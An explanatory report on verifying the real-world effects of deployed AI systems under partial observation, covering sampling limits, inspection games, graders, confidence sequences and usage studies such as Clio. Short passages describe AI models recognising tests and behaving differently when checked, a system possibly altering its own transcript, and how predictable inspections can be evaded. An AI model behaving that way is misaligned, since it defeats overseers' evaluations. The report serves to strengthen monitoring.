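# Verifying the real-world effects of deployed AI systems when they can be observed only part of the time

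## What does it mean to verify an AI system's real-world effects, and why is the view incomplete?

Verifying an AI system's real-world effects means finding out what changed in the world because people used the system, and supporting that finding with evidence an outsider could check. The system's operator, the organisation that runs it and holds its records, usually has the best view, but even that view is partial. Regulators, researchers and the people affected have less information. Direct monitoring means observing a system's actions or their results, either as they occur or from a complete record. This is rarely possible for everything that matters, so most verification relies on incomplete evidence.

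### Output, outcome and effect

Suppose a navigation app sends a driver off the ring road and through side streets, and she arrives at work at 8:50. The suggested route is the app's output. Her arrival time is the outcome, which is what followed, whatever the cause. The effect is the change that would not have happened without the app. If she would have arrived at 9:00 on the ring road, the app saved her ten minutes. If she would have arrived at 8:40, it delayed her by ten. What would have happened without the app is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it because she drove only one of the two routes.

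The app also predicted how long the drive would take. The actual duration is the ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome used to judge an output. If the company advertises "minutes saved", it has to calculate them from its own forecast of traffic on the ring road. This forecast is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, in this case the number of trips. Eighty complaints in April against forty in March may mean that the app got worse, or that twice as many people used it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat exposure as part of the question being asked rather than as a correction to apply afterwards, because a bare count of failures mixes a system's behaviour with the scale of its use.

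Other writers classify effects slightly differently. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, separates outputs (what a programme delivers), outcomes (early or medium-term results) and impacts (long-term results). It also includes the question of how much of the observed result evaluators can attribute to the AI. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects (immediate outputs), second-order effects (longer-term consequences of use) and third-order effects (broader changes in society). Both schemes sort results mainly by how far they are from the system's output, but this distance doesn't establish whether the system caused them. For example, a rise in unemployment five years later may have nothing to do with the system.

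### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

Most checking happens before anyone uses the system. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes an assurance industry built almost entirely around pre-release checkpoints that score model outputs. These tests are easy to repeat, allow comparison between systems, and can catch faults before they hurt anybody.

The limits of pre-deployment tests are partly practical. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, its input data may shift, users may change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and people may find unplanned uses for it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected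 when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

A test score also doesn't measure what happens after the system gives an answer. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate", the share of answers that contain invented content. Readers can't tell from this figure whether users notice and correct the errors or copy them into other documents. An employee may also spend an hour checking an answer that counts as correct. Schwartz and Waters compare current practice to running a clinical trial without monitoring the drug once it is on the market.

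Two episodes at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate this. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that a fault introduced on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in that period had at least one message misrouted, so the size of the problem depends heavily on whether one counts requests or users. Anthropic had run benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but its evaluations missed the degradation, in part because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

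The second episode, from spring 2026, is more instructive because the three changes behind it failed in different ways. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. Another change, an instruction to write more briefly, showed no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations then found a 3% drop on one of them. That failure could fairly be attributed to too little testing. The third is harder to explain that way. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and its tests correctly showed slightly weaker results in exchange for much shorter waits, but they could not establish whether users would be better off. Users turned out to prefer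 the stronger results, and the company reversed the change after about a month.

Better tests would reduce many of these problems, but they would not show what would have happened without the system, which depends on what people would have done instead. Neither of Anthropic's accounts estimates how much work users lost because of the degraded answers.

### Five gaps in the record

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses an AI assistant that decides 100,000 claims a month and denies 5,000 of them. Claimants can appeal, which takes about 90 days. The assistant also runs in some offices whose records the agency's evaluators cannot read. The evaluators want to know how many people go without money they are entitled to because of the assistant. The ground truth is what the rules entitle each claimant to, and a successful appeal is a proxy for a wrongful denial. The counterfactual is what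 human caseworkers would have decided, so a mistake they would also have made is not an effect of the assistant.

The evaluators can examine only a sample. If a careful review takes an hour, reviewing a month's denials alone would take 5,000 hours, so they read a few hundred files. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners also worry about the cost of human review and whether reviewers can keep pace as a system spreads.

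Outcomes also become known late. Between a denial in January and the ruling on it in April, the assistant decides roughly 300,000 more claims. This blind period, the time between a system's action and when its outcome becomes known, would be tolerable if the system stayed the same throughout, but a system can change several times before a ruling arrives. Anthropic made its three harmful changes of 2026 within 43 days, and none of them would still have been in place when a 90-day verdict arrived.

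Privacy law, contracts and commercial secrecy keep some existing records closed. Rao and colleagues cite work by Pratt and Tanjaya on activity logs containing personal data that a company may not legally share without consent, and on privacy promises to business customers that also block sharing. An operator's own staff can face restrictions too. During the 2025 episode, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. These controls protect users, but they also made the conversations that users had complained about the easiest to examine.

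In other cases the outcome is never recorded. Hardly anyone appeals against an approval, so the 95,000 approved claims may include wrongful payments that nobody detects. Wrongful denials also go undetected when the claimant gives up. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are recorded only for cases that were decided a particular way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a medical version in which a system flags a patient as high-risk, doctors intervene, and the feared event does not happen. The prediction may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked, and the intervention removed the evidence that would have shown which.

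Finally, the record may be wrong. An appeals panel can err, and a clerk can enter the wrong code. Lin and colleagues note that US crash reports on automated vehicles may be incomplete or unverified, and that several may concern the same crash. In the worst case, somebody, or the system itself, has altered the transcript, the stored record of a run. Even the remedy for missing outcomes can introduce errors. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reports on a method by Coombs and colleagues, who use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compare them with the findings of an imaging system. Staff then inspect the disagreements, so they miss cases where the extracted diagnosis and the imaging system are wrong in the same way.

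Who decides what to log matters for all five gaps. Lin and colleagues observe that the developer or operator often holds the most complete data and may also have an interest in the result. They do not conclude that an operator's own evaluation is worthless, since an outsider may lack the data to do one, but they ask operators to disclose their definitions, access and assumptions.

### Gaps that average out and gaps that do not

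The damage a gap does depends more on its cause than on its size. A gap is random if the chance that a case goes unseen is unrelated to what one wants to learn about it, and non-random otherwise.

Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 monthly denials are wrong, a true error rate of 10%. If the evaluators read 500 denials chosen at random, they should find about 50 wrong ones. One sample might contain 43 and another 58, but the average error rate across many samples would be close to 10%, so leaving the other 4,500 denials unread doesn't bias the estimate.

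Now suppose that the evaluators rely on appeals. Say that 40% of the wrongly denied claimants appeal, against 10% of the rightly denied, and that the panel always rules correctly. That gives 200 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones, so 31% of the appealed denials are wrong, three times the true rate. In general, if p is the true error rate, a the chance that a wrong decision enters the record and b the chance that a sound one does, then

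error rate in the record = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The result equals p only when a and b are equal and cancel out. When they differ, collecting more cases does not correct the error, because the formula does not include the number of cases. A year of appeals would give 7,800 cases instead of 650, which would narrow the margin of error but still yield the same wrong figure of 31%.

The same appeals can also make the error rate look too low. Dividing the 200 successful appeals by all 5,000 denials gives 4%, less than half the true rate. The UK guidance warns of this in an imagined case about grant applications, where appeals may understate the errors because not everyone whose application an official wrongly rejects will appeal. It suggests that a separate group re-check a set of decisions, but notes that this could take a lot of time. If the panel is reliable, the true rate is at least 4%. We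 can say it is at most 31% only if wrongly denied claimants appeal at least as often as the others, which is plausible but far from certain, since people who lose a claim because they struggle with forms may struggle with the appeal form too.

Real monitoring data have the same defect. One participant in the NIST workshops said that people either ignore automatic pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Another complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage, which favours newsworthy incidents. Collecting more survey responses or news reports would not fix the problem.

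An intermediate case is a gap that is uneven but has a known cause. If the agency reviews 20% of denials in cities and 5% in the countryside, the raw average gives city files too much weight. The evaluators can correct this by giving each rural file four times the weight of a city file, provided the files within each area were chosen at random. They have no files to reweight from the offices with closed records. They can only assume that those offices resemble the rest, but an office that refuses access may well be different.

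### What practitioners told NIST

The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is a broad inventory of these troubles. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they gathered into six categories of monitoring:

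| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

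Poor visibility is common to all six. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they monitor that use and share what they find, and an employer may not know which AI services its staff use on personal accounts. Every remedy raises privacy concerns. Participants asked how to review system logs without exposing the people in them, and the report cites a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could identify its user even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Rao and colleagues found agreement that monitoring is necessary but little agreement on how to do it. They call validated methods and common terminology "nascent", and one participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly reports that companies are inconsistent in collecting data on how people use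 AI applications, that they seldom follow a common standard, and that privacy questions remain unresolved.

This is evidence about what practitioners find hard. The workshop quotations come from anonymous, nearly verbatim notes, and two reviewers sorted them by theme, so the report cannot show how often monitoring fails or how much harm goes unseen as a result. The literature review stops at June 2025.

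Rao and colleagues consider only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They exclude societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models, which is hard to reconcile with a category devoted to human flourishing. They acknowledge part of this difficulty when they quote Paeth and colleagues on harm that is spread across thousands of people and may not be visible in any one of them. For the benefits agency, monitoring within those limits would cover the assistant's error rate, its logs and how claimants deal with it. Finding out whether more people in the district fell behind on their rent would require a separate study.

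## How much can occasional checks establish?

Occasional checks can put an upper limit on how often a system fails, but only if the checker chooses cases at random and recognises the failures in them, and the system behaves the same way in checked and unchecked cases. Even then, the limit is usually looser than people expect. Many operators don't run checks that meet these conditions. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe the checks clinicians do make as manual and sporadic.

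### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the evaluators at the benefits agency draw n claims at random from a month's 100,000, review them and find no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, each claim is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, the evaluators can rule out any p that would give this result a probability below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for samples larger than about 30. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

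If all 3,000 checked claims are clean, there may be no failures, but the sample can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or 100 failures a month.

| Random checks, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible per 100,000 | Chance that a sample this size includes a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 150 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
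| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 95% |

The last column comes from the same reasoning. A sample misses every failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so it includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If ten claims in 100,000 go wrong each month and the evaluators read 2,000, they will miss all ten in about four months out of five. A random sample as large as Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs would almost certainly include a failure this common, but few evaluators can read that much. Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty when they count safe miles.

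The total number of claims hardly affects the upper limit on the error rate. If a sample of 3,000 contains no errors, the limit is about 0.1% whether the system handles 100,000 claims or ten million, but in the larger system an error rate of 0.1% could affect 10,000 people.

Each failure found raises the upper limit on the failure rate, to about 4.7/n after one mistake in n checks and 6.3/n after two. If evaluators find one wrong decision among 3,000 claims, there could still be about 160 a month. When failures are common, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of failures in the sample. For 50 wrong denials in a sample of 500, the estimate is 10% plus or minus 2.6 points. To halve that margin, evaluators would have to read four times as many files.

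These formulas also assume that the evaluators draw each claim separately. Say the agency has 100 offices of equal size, and a faulty template spoils every claim in one of them. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 30 from that office. If the evaluators save on travel by choosing 30 offices and reading 100 claims in each, they still read 3,000 claims but have a 70% chance of missing the fault.

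### Faults that come and go

A check can also miss a temporary fault because of when it takes place. Suppose the agency sends its assistant a test claim once a day, and a fault lasts six hours. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that a test falls within it is 6/24, or 25%. For a fault of length d and checks at intervals of T, the chance is d/T, up to a maximum of 1.

Checks every six hours would catch every six-hour fault. Four checks at random times during the day would catch only about 68%, because some would fall close together. Even spacing therefore works better for one-off faults whose timing is unrelated to the check schedule. But if a nightly data transfer disrupts the assistant from midnight to six, a daily check at noon will never find the problem, while a daily check at a random time has a 94% chance of finding it within ten days. A sensible compromise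 is one check at a random time in each six-hour block, which catches about 83% of one-off six-hour faults and leaves no hour permanently unchecked.

Predictable checks are much less useful when an operator has something to hide. Inspection games are mathematical models of the conflict between an inspector and such an operator. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses a version in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other player can see each inspection and decides in every period whether to break the rules. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, which ends the game.

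In a simple example, an operator would save money by switching off a safety filter for one week, and an inspector can visit only once in two weeks. If the violation goes undetected, the operator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the operator is caught, the operator loses 1. If the inspector always visits in the same week, the operator can cheat in the other. The solution is to visit in week one with probability 1/3 and otherwise in week two. A violation in week one then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. An operator who waits until week two can cheat safely only if the visit has already happened, which also gives an average gain of 1/3. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the operator, because both plans have the same average gain.

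With one inspection and more periods, the inspection is equally likely to fall in any period except the last, which is 1 + b times as likely as each of the others, where b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. Over four weeks with b = 1, the probabilities are 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%. If b is zero, detection ends the game without a further penalty, and every possible set of inspection periods is equally likely, which is ordinary random sampling.

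Von Stengel also shows that an inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance, since the other player then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. But the operator can count the visits, and nothing deters it after the last one. The agency could avoid this by dropping the quota and deciding on each day's check independently. If c is the daily chance of a check, a violation brings an average gain of (1 − c) − cb, which is negative only when c is greater than 1/(1 + b). A penalty equal to the gain would require checks on more than half of all days. With a penalty ten times the gain, checks on one day in ten would be enough. These figures rest on two strong assumptions, that inspections never miss a violation and that the operator calculates correctly.

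A field experiment in Chile gives the theory some support. The government bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a trial that randomly assigned groups of markets to different inspection schedules and measured sales using surveyors who posed as customers. Unpredictable visits reduced the availability of illegal hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect.

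The researchers had expected two visits a week to work better than one, but the estimated reductions were 7 points for two visits and 16 for one, possibly because vendors who were visited more often learned the inspectors' habits faster. Hidden fish were about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under the other schedules. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so the differences between schedules are uncertain, and the trial is weak evidence that fewer inspections are better in general.

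Air monitoring in the United States has the same weakness on a larger scale. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, which roughly halves the cost per site, and it publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares those days with the days in between, using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days on average. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, so that a new reading could decide whether the county had broken the rules. It almost vanished after a period of clean air, and there was no gap around sites that measured every day. Satellites measure particles indirectly and only in mid-morning, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would follow a six-day calendar.

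### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the evaluators have recognised every failure they looked at. Real reviewers miss some failures and flag some sound cases. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that a check catches, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes. The rate at which a reviewer flags cases, the apparent rate, mixes correct and mistaken flags:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

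Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of claims, the true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 claims, the reviewer would catch 103 of the 128 real failures and wrongly flag 197 sound claims, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false.

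When failures are rare, this estimate is sensitive to small changes in specificity. At a specificity of 99% it doubles to 2.5%, and at 97% it drops to zero. The specificity is also uncertain. If the reviewer wrongly flags 4 of 200 claims known to be sound, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 99.4%, which puts the failure rate between zero and 3%. Having a second reviewer check each flag would remove many of the false alarms with little extra work.

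Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody looks again at the cases that passed. They also make a clean result weaker evidence. If the reviewer catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 claims without a flag is 3/(0.8 × 3,000), so up to 125 failures a month remain possible instead of 100. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that when an AI model does the checking, somebody also has to audit that model.

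### Correcting automatic grades with human ones

An automatic grader can read all 100,000 claims, but the evaluators don't know how often it is wrong. In prediction-powered inference, people check a random sample of the cases that the grader has read and use the disagreements to correct the total. Say the grader marks 4% of all claims as failures. In a random sample of 1,000 it marks 40, while human reviewers find 30. The grader's count is too high by 10 in 1,000, or 1 point, so the corrected estimate is 4% − 1% = 3%. If each grade is 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound case,

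corrected rate = grader's average over all cases − average of (grader − human) in the checked sample

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the grader and the humans disagree. Suppose the grader raised 15 false alarms in the sample and missed 5 failures. The differences between the grader's and the humans' verdicts then have a variance of 0.02 − 0.01² = 0.0199. Divide this by the sample size of 1,000, then add the uncertainty in the grader's overall rate (0.04 × 0.96/100,000). The square root of the result is the standard error, 0.45 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 3.9%.

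That interval is only modestly narrower than the 1.9% to 4.1% that the 1,000 human reviews would give alone. With 10 false alarms and no misses, it would shrink to 2.4% to 3.6%. With 35 false alarms and 25 misses, it would widen to 1.5% to 4.5%, and the agency would do better to ignore the grader. An advantage of this method over the formula for sensitivity and specificity is that evaluators measure the grader's errors on the agency's own claims instead of borrowing error rates from elsewhere. They still have to treat the human verdicts as ground truth.

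Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, tried prediction-powered inference on recorded sessions with AI programming assistants. They measured how many sessions a developer must test before the chance that the next one contains a new kind of failure falls below 10%. When every session had a reference label, this took 3,045 sessions on average. Prediction-powered inference needed only 896 reference labels but 8,943 sessions, so it is worthwhile only where another session costs much less than another label. Another way of combining the two sources of labels needed 3,297 reference labels, more than when every session was labelled. The reference labels came from a language model rather than people, so the experiment does not establish how much human work prediction-powered inference would save.

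### Looking more than once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single analysis of a sample whose size the evaluators fixed beforehand. If the agency draws a fresh sample every month, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve intervals excludes the true value is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Recalculating the interval as cases accumulate in a single sample also increases this risk, though more slowly. The worst practice is to keep checking and stop at the first reassuring result.

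A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. The evaluators can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

Evaluators can build such a sequence by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is u or higher. The gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. Each sound case multiplies the money by 1 + λu, and each failure multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1). If the failure rate really is u or higher, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore reject the claim as soon as the gambler reaches $20, however many cases they have checked by then.

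With u = 0.1% and λ = 1, the gambler needs 2,998 sound cases in a row, practically the same as under the rule of three. But a single failure wipes out 99.9% of the money and raises the requirement to about 9,900 cases. With λ = 0.5, a clean run has to last nearly 6,000 cases, but one failure raises this only to about 7,400. An evaluator who had fixed the sample size in advance and found one failure would need about 4,700, so the freedom to look at any time requires a larger sample. Li and colleagues avoid guessing the right stake by spreading the money evenly over many values of λ.

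The paper's own sequence gives an upper limit on the share of sessions that contain a new kind of failure. In 1,000 simulated runs on the programming sessions, the limit stayed above the true value throughout in 97.3% of runs, compared with a target of 95%. The guarantee was weak even after about 3,000 sessions, since nearly one session in ten might still contain a kind of failure that nobody had seen.

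The guarantee also requires a stable system. Li and colleagues note that if the probability of failure could change arbitrarily between cases, past cases would provide no information about the next one. When the agency updates its assistant, the evaluators should start a new sequence, or at least justify carrying over the old one.

### Rare and serious harms

Most of the cases checked in a simple random sample are ordinary. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 claims come from seriously ill people, for whom a wrong decision is especially dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. If one of those 20 decisions is wrong, the failure rate in this group could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

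In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the cases into groups and decide how many to draw from each. They might review 500 claims from ill people and 500 from everyone else. If they find 25 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second, they can estimate that 5% of the 2,000 claims from ill people and 1% of the other 98,000 contain mistakes, or 1,080 in total. The interval for ill claimants narrows to about 3% to 7%, but the margin of error on the overall rate grows from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues allow evaluators to change the mix as they learn where failures occur. The evaluators must still know how the test mix differs from real use, and every type of case must keep a reasonable chance of selection.

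The group that looks safe also needs checking. Even if the 500 ordinary claims contained no mistakes, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 0.6%, or 588 mistakes among 98,000 claims.

A limit on the failure rate also doesn't limit the damage, which depends on how severe each failure is. With 3,000 clean reviews, the rate is at most 0.1%. If a failure costs $100, the average loss is at most 10 cents per claim, but if it costs $1 million, the average could be as high as $1,000. Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can limit the expected harm when an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. For the agency, a cap on what the assistant can pay out without human approval would probably help more than another thousand reviews.

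### Behaviour that changes under observation

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. The same cars polluted far more on the road. Even a thousand passed tests would have accurately measured emissions only in the laboratory, and no calculation from those results could have shown how much the cars emitted on the road.

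The difficulty is easy to write down. If evaluators check a share f of all cases,

overall failure rate = f × rate in checked cases + (1 − f) × rate in unchecked cases

Random sampling lets evaluators assume that checked and unchecked cases fail at the same rate, apart from chance. This assumption does not hold if the system or its operator can tell which cases are being checked. Then, even if checks on 3,000 of 100,000 claims found no failures, they would put no limit on the number of failures among the other 97,000.

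AI models can recognise tests too, as Rao and colleagues noted in the NIST report. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because artificial test cases often differ from real ones in style or detail, and the model may respond to the difference. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model behaves better in it. To find that out, evaluators have to compare how it behaves in cases that look like tests and in cases that don't.

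The simplest precaution is to sample real cases from stored transcripts after the system has acted. The system can't behave differently in the sampled cases, because nobody has chosen them when it acts. It might behave well only because it treats every logged case as a possible check, but it would then behave well in all logged cases. The remaining risk is in anything the log doesn't record.

When the operator controls the log, there is a considerable risk that gaps in it aren't random. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether US air monitors stopped recording when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the researchers found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of similar behaviour. Timing alone can't prove who switched a monitor off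 or why, but an evaluator who treated the missing days as random would underestimate the pollution.

An agency that suspects its supplier of this could use its own mystery shoppers, who submit realistic claims through ordinary accounts, and compare the results with those of official tests. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, the agency would need about 2,300 claims from the mystery shoppers and as many from the official tests. If the system recognises the mystery shoppers as well, both rates will look equally good.

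## What do the operator's usage records show?

Usage records show what people ask an AI system to do and what it produces, in far more cases than reviewers could read. They are good evidence of how the system is used, but much weaker evidence of its effects, because they seldom show what happened afterwards.

### How a company summarises conversations its staff don't read

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name, in which Anthropic uses its Claude models to find patterns in millions of conversations. Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her mother, whom she names, appeal against the loss of a housing benefit. A model extracts attributes of the conversation called "facets", such as its topic and language. The model is instructed to leave out anything private, so its short summary of the topic might be "the user wants help with appealing a benefits decision".

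Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into a chosen number of clusters, often thousands. It assigns each conversation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps.

Clio then drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and description, again without private details. A model then checks the descriptions for private information, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains it. Finally, Clio groups the clusters into broader categories that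 analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

The minimum cluster size protects privacy but hides rare problems. If 30 people a month receive the same dangerous advice about an unusual medicine, their conversations will either form a cluster too small to keep or be grouped into a larger one about medicines in general. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the size thresholds and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. It used this method to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

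### Testing the summaries

To test Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 of them in 15 languages, spread over 20 categories. Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material and to overlapping categories.

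Claude both wrote and sorted these conversations, so the test may have been easier than real traffic, where people are vague and change the subject. As a partial check, human reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Among the 100 chosen at random, the figure was 93%, give or take 5 points. Most errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

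An automated auditor checked a sample of 5,000 real conversations for private information at successive stages of processing. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. Finding none in the cluster descriptions is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because 5,000 conversations produce far fewer than 5,000 clusters and the rule of three applies to the number of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages may be correlated, and they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Their test measured accidental leaks, not deliberate extraction, which is the subject of *CLIOPATRA*.

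### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It followed the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated pipeline classified a sample of conversations without showing them to the researchers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employs several of the researchers, reports an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, while the research-summary site Empirical Economics of AI gives about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025.

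Chatterji and colleagues report that three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70%, although the number of work-related messages also grew steadily.

Anthropic's Economic Index regularly reports how people use Claude. Each earlier edition used a seven-day sample, and the March 2026 edition covered 5 to 12 February. The June 2026 edition sampled conversations continuously, which showed how much the results depend on when the sample is taken. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, a surge that a week in February would have missed.

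The June edition also classifies what each conversation produced. Some 93% of conversations had an "artifact", meaning a main output such as an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). A wrong explanation counts as much as a correct one, so these figures don't measure success.

The two companies' records differ too much for either to represent AI use in general. In Clio's sample of a million Claude conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development alone accounted for over 10%.

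### What agents do

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Claude estimated that 73% of the calls had some human involvement, which is probably too high because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. It also estimated that 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

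Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. It also had no reliable way to link separate calls into one job, so sampling by call gives long jobs more weight. An agent that makes 200 edits to a program counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single payment, although the payment may matter more.

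Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it is the company's own product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This drop could reflect a change in the mix of work rather than more reliable code, since writing and data analysis roughly doubled their share. For example, if the number of repair sessions had stayed at 33,000 while all sessions grew from 100,000 to 174,000, the share would have fallen by the same amount.

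### From use to effect

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to draft an appeal against a benefits decision. Of these, 600 send the letter and 180 win, but 150 of the winners would also have won with a letter they wrote themselves. The chatbot's effect is therefore 30 additional successful appeals. The operator's records contain only the 1,000 letters, so they would look the same if the effect were zero.

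Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support. Their classification of messages is good evidence that people want help with decisions, but it can't show how much better the decisions were. How often people use AI for a task is also a poor guide to the task's importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study, released in November 2026, of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists surveyed ranked ideation and data gathering as more important to research results.

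The Claude Code study comes closer to measuring outcomes, although Anthropic states that it does not observe them. A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had succeeded. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions by apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time and at least partial success 77%. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figures were 28–33% and 91–92%. The rates differ more between the two definitions of success than between skill levels.

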